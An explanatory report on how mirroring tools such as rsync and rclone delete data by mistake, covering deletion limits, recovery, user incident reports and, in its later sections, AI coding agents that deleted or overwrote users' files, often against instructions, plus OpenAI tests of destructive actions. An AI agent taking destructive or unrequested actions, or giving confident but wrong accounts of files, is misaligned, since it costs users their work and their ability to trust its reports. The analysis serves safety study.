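A limit therefore reduces the loss from each run, but repeated runs can still delete everything. If the backup runs every night and nobody reads the warnings, rsync deletes another 50 files each time, and the destination is empty after 18 nights. An agent that treats exit code 25 as a temporary error and keeps retrying could empty it in minutes.

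A deletion limit also doesn't protect files from being overwritten. In the reversed laptop run, rsync with a limit of 50 would delete 50 of the 120 new files and keep the other 70, but it would still replace the 60 edited files with their older versions. Rclone would stop at the limit, but by default it deletes only after copying, so it would already have replaced the edited files.

The intended laptop run deletes 20 files, so a limit of 50 would allow it, but the same limit would also let an empty source wipe out a folder of 40 files. Ana could instead take the limit from a dry run. If the preview shows 20 deletions, she can run the real command with `--max-delete=20`. If the disk is unmounted by then, the command would delete at most 20 files, though they may not be the 20 in the preview.

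Setting rsync's limit to 0 makes it warn about unmatched files without deleting any. Versions of rsync from before March 2008 treat 0 as unlimited, so the manual recommends -1 if one of those versions might run the command. In rclone, -1 is the default and means no limit, so reusing the cautious rsync setting there would leave deletions unlimited. Rclone's two-way `bisync` command also has a `--max-delete` option, but its value is a percentage, and rclone checks it before changing anything.

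Rclone's `--max-delete-size` option also caps the total size of deletions. Users can set a default for any rclone option through an environment variable, a named setting that programs read when they start. Setting `RCLONE_MAX_DELETE=50` on a machine where an agent works would limit each of the agent's rclone commands to 50 deletions, unless the agent set a different limit.

The manuals for AWS's tool and gcloud list no deletion limit. A script can imitate one by counting the delete lines in a dry run and stopping if there are too many. The script counts before anything is deleted, so it can save all 900 files, as long as nothing changes before the real run.

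Rclone's `--interactive` option gives the user another chance to stop by asking before each deletion. But pressing Return means yes, and a user facing 900 prompts might well type `!`, which approves all remaining deletions.

### Getting files back

What the owner can recover after a wrong run depends mostly on choices made beforehand. Rsync and rclone both have a `--backup-dir` option that moves files the run would otherwise delete or overwrite into a separate folder. In the reversed laptop run, this would save the 120 new files and the edited versions of the other 60, which is more than a deletion limit could save.

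Rsync interprets a relative path for the folder of saved files as starting from the destination, so the folder can end up inside the mirror, where the next run could treat the saved files as having no match in the source. Rclone requires the folder to be in the same storage account as the destination, and outside the destination unless a filter excludes it. If rclone later saves another file with the same path, it overwrites the first one. A user in the forum thread therefore recommended a new folder for each run, named after the current time.

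Users can also keep the saved files where they are, under new names. Rsync's `--backup` adds `~` to the end of each name. When used with `--delete`, it also keeps later runs from deleting files with that ending, unless the user adds `--delete-excluded`. Rclone's `--suffix` doesn't protect the renamed files, so the next sync deletes them unless the user excludes them.

The manuals for AWS's tool and gcloud list no option of this kind, so their users depend on the storage service to keep deleted files. A versioned bucket keeps the old version whenever someone overwrites or deletes a file. Google's soft delete keeps deleted and overwritten files for a fixed period even without versioning. Google Cloud notes that gsutil, the older tool, doesn't support soft delete, so anyone who deleted files with it has to restore them some other way. Gsutil's mirroring command also copies only the current version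 of each file, so mirroring a versioned bucket back to a laptop doesn't bring back deleted files.

A snapshot records the contents of a whole disk or folder at one moment so that the owner can restore them later. Some file systems and backup programs take snapshots on a schedule.

| Protection | On by default? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| `--backup-dir` in rsync or rclone | No | Until someone removes the saved files |
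| Versioning in Amazon's or Google's storage | No | Until someone, or an automatic clean-up rule, removes the old versions |
| Google's soft delete | Yes, for new buckets | Seven days, unless the owner changes the period or turns it off |
| Snapshots | Usually not | As long as the schedule keeps them |

Versioning and soft delete cover only files in the bucket. They help if an empty source wipes out a cloud backup, but in a reversed run the bucket is the source and the deletions happen on the laptop. The 120 new files were never in the bucket, so only something on the laptop's side, such as a snapshot or a backup folder, can restore them.

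Soft delete also allows only seven days for recovery. A mirror from an unmounted disk exits with code 0 and logs no errors, so an owner who checks the backup only once a month could easily miss that deadline.

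## Reports from people who mirrored the wrong way

People have reported accidentally deleting data with mirroring commands on forums and mailing lists since at least 2006. Most wanted help, so they usually described the command they had run and what they had expected. They made five kinds of mistakes: swapping the source and destination, running the command from the wrong folder, misunderstanding what it does, mirroring from an empty source, and running two mirrors in the wrong order.

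### Swapped locations and wrong folders

In 2025 the owner of a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, lost files in a reversed run. The owner normally mirrored a folder on the Pi to Microsoft's OneDrive but hadn't done so for a couple of weeks. This time the command was roughly:

```
rclone sync -v Onedrive:data /home/pi/data
```

OneDrive was now the source, so rclone deleted recent files from the Pi. The owner expected to find them in the Pi's trash folder, but only the graphical file manager puts files there. The owner had a backup from about two weeks earlier, but it lacked one or two recent files that the owner wanted. The owner shut the Pi down to avoid overwriting the deleted data and considered trying a recovery tool.

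In *Need to Recover Deleted Files from Local OneDrive Folder on Linux*, a post on a Microsoft forum, a user meant to update OneDrive from a local folder, but the sync ran the other way and the local files disappeared. The user couldn't recover them from OneDrive's recycle bin because they had only ever been on the user's machine.

On November 24, 2025, lm2 (2025), a user of rclone's forum, reported running a download command while in the wrong folder. The destination was `./`, the current folder, so rclone deleted unrelated files there. From the log, lm2 estimated that dozens or even hundreds were gone, including part of a Firefox profile and some encrypted files, probably from an old backup. lm2 asked whether rclone could undo the command, but it can't. A helper could only suggest trying an undelete program, and using full paths and `--backup-dir` next time.

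The command may have had a second fault. Without its extra options, it was:

```
rclone sync -P tribunal:/en-direct-du-tribunal/* ./
```

Rclone doesn't treat an asterisk in a path as a wildcard, so it would have looked for a folder named `*`. If the storage service returned an empty list for that path, the command would have emptied the correct folder too. The helper advised dropping the asterisk, but nobody in the thread checked what rclone had found at the source.

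### Wrong beliefs about what a command does

In *All files get deleted*, a newcomer using rclone on an Android phone synced Dropbox to the phone's internal storage, expecting the Dropbox files to be added to those already there. The files transferred, but the phone's other files then disappeared because the destination was the top folder of its storage. The user planned to try a third-party recovery app.

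Other people expect "sync" to delete. A commenter on the AWS question by Kong wrote in 2019 that he had expected `aws s3 sync` to remove unmatched files by default, because that would distinguish it from AWS's copy command.

Options cause similar confusion. In a 2009 mailing-list thread, someone was moving television recordings to a new drive before reusing the old one. Ciesielski (2009), in *rsync deleted source and destination while moving recordings to a new drive*, quotes the owner's account. The first copy went well. The owner then repeated the command with `--del`, believing that this would delete each recording from the old drive once it was safely on the new one:

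```
rsync -avrpPH --del /mnt/data-a/mythtv/recordings /mnt/data-b/mythtv/recordings/
```

The owner had considered a dry run but skipped it, and afterwards found both folders empty. But `--del` never deletes from the source, as Avenard (2009) pointed out in the same thread. Rsync has a separate option for that, `--remove-source-files`. Ciesielski suggested looking for a second recordings folder inside the first, which is where rsync puts files when the source has no trailing slash. That could explain why the new drive looked empty, but not why the old one was empty.

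A user in *GCloud rsync removes files it shouldn't* had read the right manual and still got a surprising result. They were testing uploads to a Google bucket and wanted to transfer only new files and delete old ones:

```
gcloud storage rsync -r -n --delete-unmatched-destination-objects FOLDER gs://BUCKET
```

A user mirrored a folder to a bucket twice with gcloud's `-n` option, which should only stop the tool from overwriting files. The first run worked, but the second emptied the bucket, even though nothing in the folder had changed. Someone replying for Google reproduced the fault and found that it went away without `-n`. They also said that `-n` should have started a dry run, but they had confused gcloud's manual with that of gsutil, where `-n` does start one. The user solved the problem by dropping `-n`, which the job didn't need.

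### Two mirrors in the wrong order

Kong's 2015 question is about a scheduled job with two commands:

```
aws s3 sync s3://my-bucket/ ./ --delete
aws s3 sync ./ s3://my-bucket/ --delete
```

The bucket held 1.jpg, while the server held 1.jpg and a new image, 2.jpg, which Kong expected the job to upload. But the first command made the server match the bucket, so it deleted 2.jpg before the second command could upload it.

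John Rotenstein replied that `--delete` should be used only when copying from the "master" location, and suggested experimenting with the order. Running the upload first would have saved 2.jpg, but it would also have put back old images that Kong had deleted from the bucket and wanted deleted from the server too. Kong therefore needed either a two-way sync that keeps a record of earlier runs or a rule that people add and delete images only on the server.

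### Empty and damaged sources

Rahul Nabar gave an unusually complete account of an empty-source loss, which McCutchen (2010), in *rsync mirror solution*, quotes and answers. Nabar's backup server copied the home folders of a production server every night at 1:10:

```
rsync -av --delete root@production_server::home /production_server_home_bkup
```

Whenever Nabar's team checked the backup, it was an accurate copy. The production server had a RAID array, a group of disks that work as one, usually so that the data survives if a disk fails. One weekend the array failed. The home folder was temporarily unmounted, and the nightly job erased every file on the backup before anyone noticed.

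McCutchen suggested using a source path that would disappear along with the disk. Nabar could put a link called `me` in the home folder, pointing back to that folder, and give `home/me/` as the source. If the disk disappeared, the link would too, and rsync would stop with an error instead of finding an empty folder.

In *rsync --delete*, Dexter (2006) reported losing a whole backup when a network folder wasn't mounted. Dexter had read the manual and counted on rsync's protection against read errors, which doesn't cover an empty folder.

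The user in *Source mount check?* was luckier. Their regular `rclone sync /mnt/Drive1 /mnt/Drive2` had run without trouble for years until the source drive unmounted itself, apparently during a run. The user was watching, saw rclone deleting the backup and stopped it. They recovered all of their data, about 10 terabytes, because the source drive still worked and there was a third copy elsewhere. Checking the mount before each run wouldn't have been enough, because runs lasted from 30 minutes to two hours and the drive could unmount after the check. The user concluded that they had been using rclone to avoid paying for a RAID array. An array might have prevented this fault, but in Nabar's case the array failed.

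Even a read error doesn't always stop the deletions. In *rsync deletes target files after source drive failure*, Middelberg (2009) posted a log from a backup of a failing disk. It shows input/output errors for several folders, followed by deletions at the destination from inside one of them. The command didn't include `--ignore-errors`, so according to the manual, rsync should have kept the files.

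A damaged source can be as harmful as an empty one. KDE, a free-software project, kept about 1,500 code repositories on a main server, with several mirrors that shared the load and served as backups. The mirrors used Git rather than any of the four tools. On March 22, 2013, after security updates, the main server restarted with a corrupted file system. According to the project's postmortem, quoted in *The Great KDE Disaster of 2013*, every established mirror had badly corrupted repositories, and many or all of them were missing.

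One new server avoided the damage. KDE had set up copying to it only the day before, and its regular update happened to begin while the main server was restarting. The request for the latest list of projects timed out, so the script skipped that step and tried to update the repositories it already had. That failed too, because the main server couldn't send valid data, so the copies stayed intact. The next day, Cooksley (2013) announced in *Downtime Notification* that KDE had restored all its repositories from another system and knew of no lost work.

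The episode worried developers of PostgreSQL, a database program. Lane (2013), in *Interesting post-mortem on a near disaster with git*, proposed deliberately keeping some copies a day or two out of date, so that someone could catch a fault before it spread. The project already made two file backups a day and kept some for weeks. Stefan Kaltenbrunner said it also had the resources to run delayed copies if people wanted them. Magnus Hagander agreed, and noted that they had recently caught a faulty change because their public copy wasn't an exact mirror, which would have copied the fault.

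### Which errors show in the command

A person or agent checking a command before it runs can see only some of these errors in its text.

| Error | Visible in the command? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped source and destination | Only to someone who knows which copy has the current work | Recent files in both places |
| Wrong folder | No, if a path is relative | The working directory |
| Wrong belief about a command or option | Usually, to someone who knows the tool and the user's aim | The manual for that tool, and a dry run |
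| Empty source | No | The files at the source |
| Two mirrors in the wrong order | Yes, to someone who sees both commands | Where people add and delete files |

### When the tool may not be to blame

Users sometimes misidentify the cause of a loss. In *Rclone sync deletes all files on remote when scheduled on OMV*, the owner of a home server had two daily jobs that mirrored backups to another computer:

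```
rclone sync /docker/omada debianbackup:debian_hdd_backup/omv_backup/docker/omada
rclone sync /docker/mariadb debianbackup:debian_hdd_backup/omv_backup/docker/mariadb
```

Both worked when the owner started them by hand. When the server ran them overnight, files disappeared from the other computer even though they were still at the source. The owner turned on logging, and the first night went well. After the second night, a folder that should have held seven daily backups had only the latest one, and the database files were gone.

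According to its log, the database job checked 137 files, transferred 16 and deleted none. A helper replied that rclone had no known bug that deleted files still present at the source, and that something else must have removed these files afterwards. The owner said nothing else used that folder.

The log supports the helper on the database files. The other job is less clear because rclone deleted 63 files there, which could have included the six missing backups. Rclone can log the name of each file it deletes, but nobody in the thread named the 63. The helper suggested listing the files in both places before and after each run, but the thread closed without those lists.

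Helpers often suspect an empty source when a user can't explain a total loss. In *Migration "delete" problem*, agente spent a week copying data to a new server, then ran rsync again with `--delete` and lost the whole copy. A reply said only an empty source could explain this, but a source path one folder too high or too low could also have left every file unmatched, and agente didn't post the full command. In *Rsync sometimes decides to delete all data* (2020), a nightly backup occasionally deleted everything, and a reply asked whether rsync had found an empty folder.

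Some data reported as lost still exists. In *Encrypted B2*, a user moved encrypted pictures to a new storage provider, ran a second sync and thought it had deleted them. Through rclone's encryption layer, the user could see only 7 files, totalling 96 kilobytes, but the storage itself held 15,551 files, totalling about 90 gigabytes. The pictures were still there, under names that the encryption layer didn't recognise.

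### Should the tools warn more?

The Android user asked for a warning that beginners would see before a sync. One person in the thread called `sync` a "known footgun for new users", meaning a feature people easily hurt themselves with. Another answered that many tools are dangerous if misused and pointed to the warnings in rclone's manual. The first person agreed that destructive features were fine in the command-line program but wanted the phone app changed, because the mistake was easier to make there and almost impossible to reverse.

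In *Anyway to disable Rclone from deleting local files?*, a user who had lost nothing wanted a setting to stop rclone from ever deleting local files. They knew `sync` could delete them and feared a typo or a bug. Someone replied that people likely to make this mistake probably wouldn't turn the setting on. Some versions of Linux had tried asking for confirmation before deleting files, but users generally removed the prompt. The replier thought file permissions were a better safeguard.

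Some people also mirror from an empty folder on purpose. One user in the Android thread regularly did this to clear out working folders because it was faster than the usual delete command. A tool that refused every empty source would block this use, though an extra option could allow it.

Reading the manual might have helped the Android user. It would have been less help to the Raspberry Pi owner, who knew which way the backup should run but typed it the wrong way round. Dexter, the Google user and the owner of the television recordings had all read their manuals, though the last of them read rsync's quickly and still misunderstood `--del` after rereading it. A longer warning in a manual would do little to prevent a typing mistake or a disk unmounting at night, but a check at the start of the run could catch some of these.

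Mare (2014), in *don't sync if it would result in more than NUM deletions*, asked for an rsync option that would cancel a sync if it would delete too many files, because a scheduled job with `--max-delete` can still delete them a few at a time. Twelve years later, rsync's manual still doesn't describe one. In *FML*, an rclone user who worried about typing the wrong date in a folder's name asked for confirmation prompts and was invited to file a formal request. Rclone now offers these prompts through `--interactive`, which its manual recommends to people who are still learning.

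How much inconvenience a check is worth depends partly on how often it would prevent a loss, and we can't learn that from these reports. A nightly job that goes wrong once in three years has run correctly more than a thousand times, and people rarely post about those runs. Most people also don't report a loss if they quietly restore the files or never notice it. Some people also recommend deletion. Cipriani (2020), in *migrating git data with rsync*, tells a cautionary tale about moving an employer's code to a new server and advises using `--delete`.

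*Optional settings to provide protection from accidental mass deleting of folders* proposes limits on deletions in cloud storage that rclone makes available as an ordinary folder, partly because language models now control terminals. One limit would stop a run of deletions after, for example, 500 gigabytes, so that a person, script or AI would have to start again to delete more. Someone replied that "before that we had clumsy users" and listed existing safeguards, such as making the folder read-only, choosing storage that keeps old versions, and giving an AI a restricted set of rclone tools instead of the command line.

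## Reports of AI agents deleting data

Web searches turn up no public report of an AI agent losing data through `rsync --delete`, `aws s3 sync --delete`, `rclone sync` or Windows's `robocopy /MIR`. This holds for Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the agent in the code editor Cursor. A case may still exist, because web searches can miss posts in these products' issue trackers, and people who lose files don't always know which command deleted them.

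Agents have deleted data in other ways, though, and some of these cases involved mistakes that would also cause data loss in mirroring, such as treating an old copy as the current one. They are indirect evidence that an agent could confuse two copies when mirroring, but we can't tell from the reports how often agents get this right.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, companies' disclosures, court records and news reports, and found 602 candidates, then merged 115 duplicates. Each event needed a source that the team could open and a word-for-word quotation from it. A second person checked all the labels but could see the existing ones, so the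 check didn't test whether two people would agree independently.

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm to someone. Nobody knows how many agent runs ended without incident, so the 24% can't be used as the chance that an agent will do damage. It also depends on how events came to light. Security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 242 of the 336 records, and only 3 of those involved real harm. Another 38 are failures with no attacker, and 34 of those involved real harm. A mirroring command that deleted data by mistake would belong in this last group, as does the July 2025 incident in which a Replit coding agent reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

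Kumar and colleagues don't name any sync or backup task, and the registry has no category for either. The agent's tool access is marked "unknown" in all 487 records, and the sources rarely made clear whether the damage was reversible. Anyone looking for mirroring accidents would have to read the records one by one. The count also depends on what the collectors looked for. All 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied were about misused files.

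### A script that emptied its destination first

The case most like a mirror happened in July 2026. In *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a Cursor user called Johan describes losing his notes. He had asked the agent to rename two code projects and to make a zip file of a starter version of his note collection, which should unpack as "Light Life". The agent ran a script that it had written in an earlier session. Its command gave the starter folder as the source but didn't name a destination. By default the script used `../Light Life`, the folder where Johan kept his live notes. Before copying anything, it ran this line:

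```
fs.rmSync(outDir, { recursive: true, force: true })
```

This deleted the output folder and everything in it. The script then put the starter files in its place. A mirror between the same two folders would also have left only the starter files in the live output folder.

The agent tried to repair the damage by downloading Johan's private copy from GitHub. That copy held only the basic structure of the collection, because he had told Git to ignore his daily notes, projects and tasks. The restored folder looked right but lacked those files, which could be recovered only if Google Drive had kept older versions.

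The agent had written the delete line itself, so it probably didn't misunderstand the command. More likely, it was wrong about which folder the default pointed to or what that folder contained. The zip file and the live notes had the same name, which may explain the default. But it's unclear from Johan's account whether the agent reread the script before running it. If it didn't, it may not have been thinking about the deletion when it ran the script.

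A Cursor employee replied that the product's deletion checks look for recognisable commands and don't inspect the logic inside a script. A script that called `rsync --delete` would presumably also pass the checks. A command can be misleading even when all of it is visible. In *Critical incident*, a thread about an agent that deleted a user's Documents folder, a Cursor employee pointed out that a chain of commands can look like a harmless `xcopy`, a Windows copying command, and still end in `rmdir /s /q`, which deletes a folder without asking for confirmation.

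### Older copies that replaced newer ones

A reversed run replaces the newer copy with the older one. Agents have also done this with plain copies. *Agent erased informed manual remote work* (2026) is a detailed report by Jörg Kunze, a physicist who uses Cursor to write prototype programs. He kept one program both on his workstation, where Git tracked its history, and on a Raspberry Pi, where he tested it. On June 7, 2026, he told the agent that the Pi's version was ahead and that it must not undo his manual edits there. Later in the session, he told it to commit and deploy.

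The agent used `scp`, a plain copying command, to replace the Pi's main file with the workstation's version, without first reading the Pi's version. The Pi's file was 61,532 bytes, and its replacement was 63,507. Kunze found no backup. The agent redid one of his edits on the workstation because he knew what it was.

The agent used `scp` correctly and uploaded in the direction Kunze had ordered. Its mistake was failing to bring the Pi's edits into the workstation's copy before deploying, as Kunze's written rules for the project required. According to the session's transcript, the two copies of the file were identical at the start, so the agent may have relied on an outdated comparison. It may also have taken "deploy" as permission to ignore the earlier warning. The file sizes, checksums and timeline in Kunze's report aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

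Cursor's staff answered that written rules influence a model but don't guarantee that it will comply. They advised requiring approval for `scp`, `rsync` and `rm`, or adding a small program that blocks uploads to other machines. Kunze objected that approval wouldn't have helped, because he had ordered the deployment himself and assumed that the agent had already fetched the Pi's version. He also doesn't know the commands well enough to judge them. His objection would apply equally to a mirror, because an approval prompt can show exactly the command the user expects without showing that an earlier step was skipped.

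*Codex overwrote months of my local project work* describes a larger loss. The user gave Codex a link to an online copy of a project, said the code there was outdated, and asked if it could "update from that / use it". The newest work was on the user's own machine. Codex copied the old version into the local project, replacing months of work. The user searched Git's records, the editor's history and the disk, but recovered nothing.

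The result was the same as if a mirroring command had been run in the wrong direction, but the cause is less certain. Updating a project from an old copy could mean making the project match that copy or taking only a few useful parts from it. The wording allowed the first reading, but the user's warning counted against it. The post doesn't include the commands, so it's impossible to tell whether Codex misjudged which copy was newer, misread the request or made a mistake while merging. The user had set Codex to ask for approval before potentially unsafe actions, but this didn't prevent the loss.

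*I let Claude delete my local OneDrive* describes an agent error that is easier to identify. The writer had two folders of OneDrive data, of 52 and 93 gigabytes, left by two installations of the program. Claude checked modification dates and storage sizes, then labelled the larger folder "Stale" in a table, although it was the active one. The writer deleted it with `rm -rf`, and OneDrive immediately asked them to sign in again. The files survived only because OneDrive had already uploaded them.

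Claude was wrong about where the live data was, which is what someone setting up a mirror most needs to know, though it didn't run the deletion. The writer had read the table before acting and felt that this counted as supervision. They now argue that it didn't, because they had checked Claude's summary and not the folders. Listing the larger folder's contents would have taken about 30 seconds.

### Requests for a backup or a sync

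*Critical Data Mismanagement and Accidental 100GB Migration by AI Agent* reports that on May 10, 2026, a user asked Cursor's agent to back up one business project to OneDrive every 15 minutes. The agent moved the user's entire D: drive, more than 100 gigabytes, into a folder that OneDrive syncs to the cloud. Sales data and tax filings disappeared from their usual places.

A Cursor employee thought the files were almost certainly recoverable, because OneDrive can leave placeholders on a machine while the contents stay in the cloud. As general advice, the employee also suggested blocking several commands, including `robocopy /MIR`. The employee asked which command the agent had run, but the thread contains no answer. A mirror leaves its source unchanged, so a mirroring command alone wouldn't explain why the files left the D: drive. The agent seems to have started from the wrong folder and perhaps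 also moved files when it should have copied them.

The word "sync" caused trouble for Kunze in March 2026, almost three months before he lost his edits on the Pi. As he recounts in *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands* (2026), he asked the agent for "git and sync", meaning that the workstation and the remote machine should match. The remote machine refused the update because its project folder contained unsaved changes, as far as Git was concerned. The agent then ran this command on it:

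```
git stash push -u -m 'pre-sync 2026-03-22 PC merge'
```

`git stash -u` stores unfinished changes and files that Git isn't tracking inside Git, and removes them from the working folder. On this machine, the untracked files included credential files, which held passwords or keys that the running program needed. The update then succeeded and the two machines matched, as Kunze had asked, but the credentials were no longer where the program looked for them. A Cursor employee told him that Git should still have them and gave him the commands to restore them.

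The `-u` option is meant to clear the folder, so the agent was probably using the command as intended, but it missed the importance of the untracked files. Kunze does not report whether the agent listed these files before removing them, so it either saw them and misjudged their purpose or acted without knowing what was there. An agent could make the same mistake with a mirroring command, because files that exist only on the machine that runs a program have no match on the workstation and could be deleted.

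### Deletions in the wrong place

In September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted about 48,000 live files while rebuilding a test environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. The environment contained junctions, Windows links that make a folder appear at a second path. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, so the deletion passed through them into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git data so badly that the history was unrecoverable. According to the headline of Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), the deletion took just over 100 seconds.

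Neither article mentions a mirroring command or mirrored folders. A junction can look like a mirror because the same files appear in two places, but there is only one copy, so deleting the apparent spare deletes the original. If SC Media UK's account is accurate, the agent was therefore wrong about the state of the files. That account is a short summary of Fadilpašić's article and doesn't quote the command.

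Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given Codex full access to the machine without a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can reach. The model tried to point `$HOME`, a setting that holds the path of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. OpenAI had investigated the reports, so its diagnosis that the model deleted the wrong folder is better evidence than a user's guess. A mirror whose destination is written as `$HOME` would carry the same risk, since the command is identical whether `$HOME` points to the temporary folder or the real home folder.

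OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the model, describes another mistake about the target. The model ran a cleanup on virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that the user hadn't named. An agent can fully understand a cleanup command and still run it on the wrong machine.

In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI overwrote all but one of a user's files by trying to move them into a folder that didn't exist, according to the AI Incident Database. The database's *Gemini CLI* page summarises a report by the user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta, that the agent had misinterpreted a failed attempt to create the folder and carried on as if it existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each move may replace the previous file. The agent should have recognised from the failed command that the folder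 was missing.

### Missing records and failed reads

None of these cases involved an empty source. The nearest parallel involves Terraform, a program that makes a company's rented servers and databases match a written description and keeps a record of what it has built. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how the writer moved to a new computer without bringing that record, so Terraform planned to build everything again.

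The writer noticed a long list of things being created and stopped Claude to ask why. Claude correctly explained that Terraform had found no existing infrastructure, but by then the run had already created some duplicates. Claude could explain what the empty record meant when asked, but it hadn't stopped because of it. The writer then told Claude to identify the duplicates so that they could delete only those, but in the end the production database was lost.

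Terraform created duplicates because a record was missing, which differs from a mirroring command deleting too much because its source is empty. The danger came afterwards, when someone had to separate the duplicates from the originals.

Sometimes the software around the model may delete the files. In June 2026 a Cursor user reported in *Remote-SSH physically deletes recently-edited tracked files when a second client connects* that five recently edited files had vanished from a remote machine about 17 seconds after a second connection opened. Git's log showed no operation that could explain it. The user suspected that Cursor had compared the folder with an outdated or empty list of files and deleted whatever wasn't on it. Cursor's staff agreed that it looked like a bug on their side and that Git wasn't responsible, but they didn't confirm that a list of files was the cause.

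A user of Google AI Studio, a website for building programs with Google's models, proposed a similar explanation in *Critical Workspace Sync Failure*. The user suggested that the site treats a folder it couldn't read in time as empty, then deletes the files from the cloud copy to match. Rsync and rclone normally avoid this by not deleting files after a read error. The theory is unconfirmed. Much of the thread reads like pasted chatbot output, including a claim that thousands of users were probably affected, and the only person who replied asked for details of the project. If both users are right, no model chose to delete the files, so these cases aren't evidence of what models understand.

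### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

After a loss, people often ask the agent what happened, and it usually gives a fluent answer. In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of a user's files on a Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's later explanation, which identified this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The `~/` at the end stands for the user's home folder, so the explanation was correct. But Claude found the error by reading a log the user supplied, which anyone who knew the command could have done. We can't tell from the answer whether the agent had noticed the `~/` before running the command.

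A model writes this kind of explanation from the text it has at the time, which includes the user's complaint and often the result of the command. An agent could write the same apology whether it never considered the danger or considered it and went ahead. In the OneDrive case, Claude conceded that it had matched the user's description to the wrong folder, but the writer thought Claude had contradicted the description outright. Those are different mistakes, and we can't tell from the apology which one Claude made.

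An agent's explanation for missing files can also be a guess. In *Source file deletion*, a user asked Cursor why three source files had disappeared. Cursor suggested that an earlier operation had resumed and restored an old state of the files, or that a Git command had mishandled symbolic links. The user replied that none of the files involved symbolic links.

Records made at the time are more useful. *claude code ate my repo* describes a single Git commit (a saved set of changes) that deleted 876 files during a session about audio transcription. Nobody had asked for a deletion or run Git's command for one. The writer had been running several Claude Code sessions at once on the same project. Claude investigated by reading the transcripts of its own sessions, so it could trace events that the session's participants hadn't discussed.

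Judging whether an agent foresaw a deletion requires a record of what it did and wrote before the command ran, including whether it listed the destination and what it told the user to expect. Gupta published what he presented as the full record of his session with Gemini CLI. Most other users posted only a summary, a few commands or the agent's apology.

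## Tests of whether agents preserve data while working

Tests can show more than accident reports because researchers choose which files exist at the start and can check which remain at the end. OpenAI and two academic groups have run tests in which an agent does a job and loses marks for the damage it causes. None of these tests appears to include a mirroring command, a reversed run or an empty source, but some of the mistakes they measure would also make a mirroring command go wrong.

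### OpenAI's destructive-actions evaluation

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the agent must complete a task without overwriting changes and data that OpenAI has planted to simulate the user's. OpenAI calls the planting adversarial, presumably because the changes are placed where an agent doing the task is likely to overwrite them. Suppose the agent is adding a feature to a program, and the user meanwhile edits a line in one of the program's files. If the agent then rewrites that file from its own earlier copy, it will finish the task but lose the user's edit.

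OpenAI reports two scores. The avoidance-only score measures whether the agent left the planted material intact. The combined score also requires the agent to complete the task correctly. An agent that did nothing would presumably get a perfect avoidance-only score and a combined score of zero.

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The table also includes results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, three months before the GPT-5.6 card.

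| Model | Avoidance only, April card | Avoidance only, July card | Avoidance and correctness, July card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If both scores are shares of the same runs, GPT-5.5 kept the user's data but failed the task in 44% of runs, and Sol did so in 39%. The avoidance scores may therefore include some runs in which the agent got stuck before it could do any damage.

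The planted changes resemble the 120 new files in the laptop example, and OpenAI would presumably fail an agent that mirrored an older copy over them. But OpenAI's account of the test includes no example tasks, so it's unclear whether any task gives an agent a reason to run a mirroring command.

### Why Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5

OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's and notes that the two models tie on the combined score. The difference looks larger when the scores are given as failure rates, which are 12% for GPT-5.5 and 17% for Sol. Luna fails 27% of the time, more than twice as often as GPT-5.5.

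OpenAI also changed the test conditions. It used to evaluate and release its models with extra cautionary instructions in the prompt, which helped them avoid overwriting data. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even when the prompt lacks those instructions, while also making the model more autonomous.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the cautionary instructions when it retested GPT-5.5 for the July card. If it did, Sol came close to GPT-5.5's score even though only GPT-5.5 was reminded to be careful. If it didn't, Sol did worse under the same conditions. Part of the difference could also be chance, since GPT-5.5's score moved by 0.02 between the two cards and OpenAI doesn't give a margin of error for this test.

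Another result in the July card supports the less favourable reading. In separate coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for. The rates were low for both models.

Outside criticism has been harsher, though it isn't specifically about the avoidance score. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong forum post about a later model, calls Sol "a lot worse" than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models at avoiding destructive actions and resisting hidden instructions in the material it reads. The post also objects to OpenAI drawing broad conclusions about alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from figures on everyday tasks. That objection matters less for mirroring, because backing up a laptop is an everyday task.

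Training has a practical advantage over a cautionary prompt, because a prompt only works if someone includes it. But neither is enough if the agent is wrong about which files need protecting. An agent that mistakes the laptop for the backup could delete the owner's new work while believing it was following the rule.

### Undoing the agent's work but not the user's

A second test in the GPT-5.5 card is closer to mirroring. After a long session, the agent has to undo its own changes while keeping work that a simulated user did in the same place. OpenAI reports separate scores for perfect reversion and for preserving the user's work.

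| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
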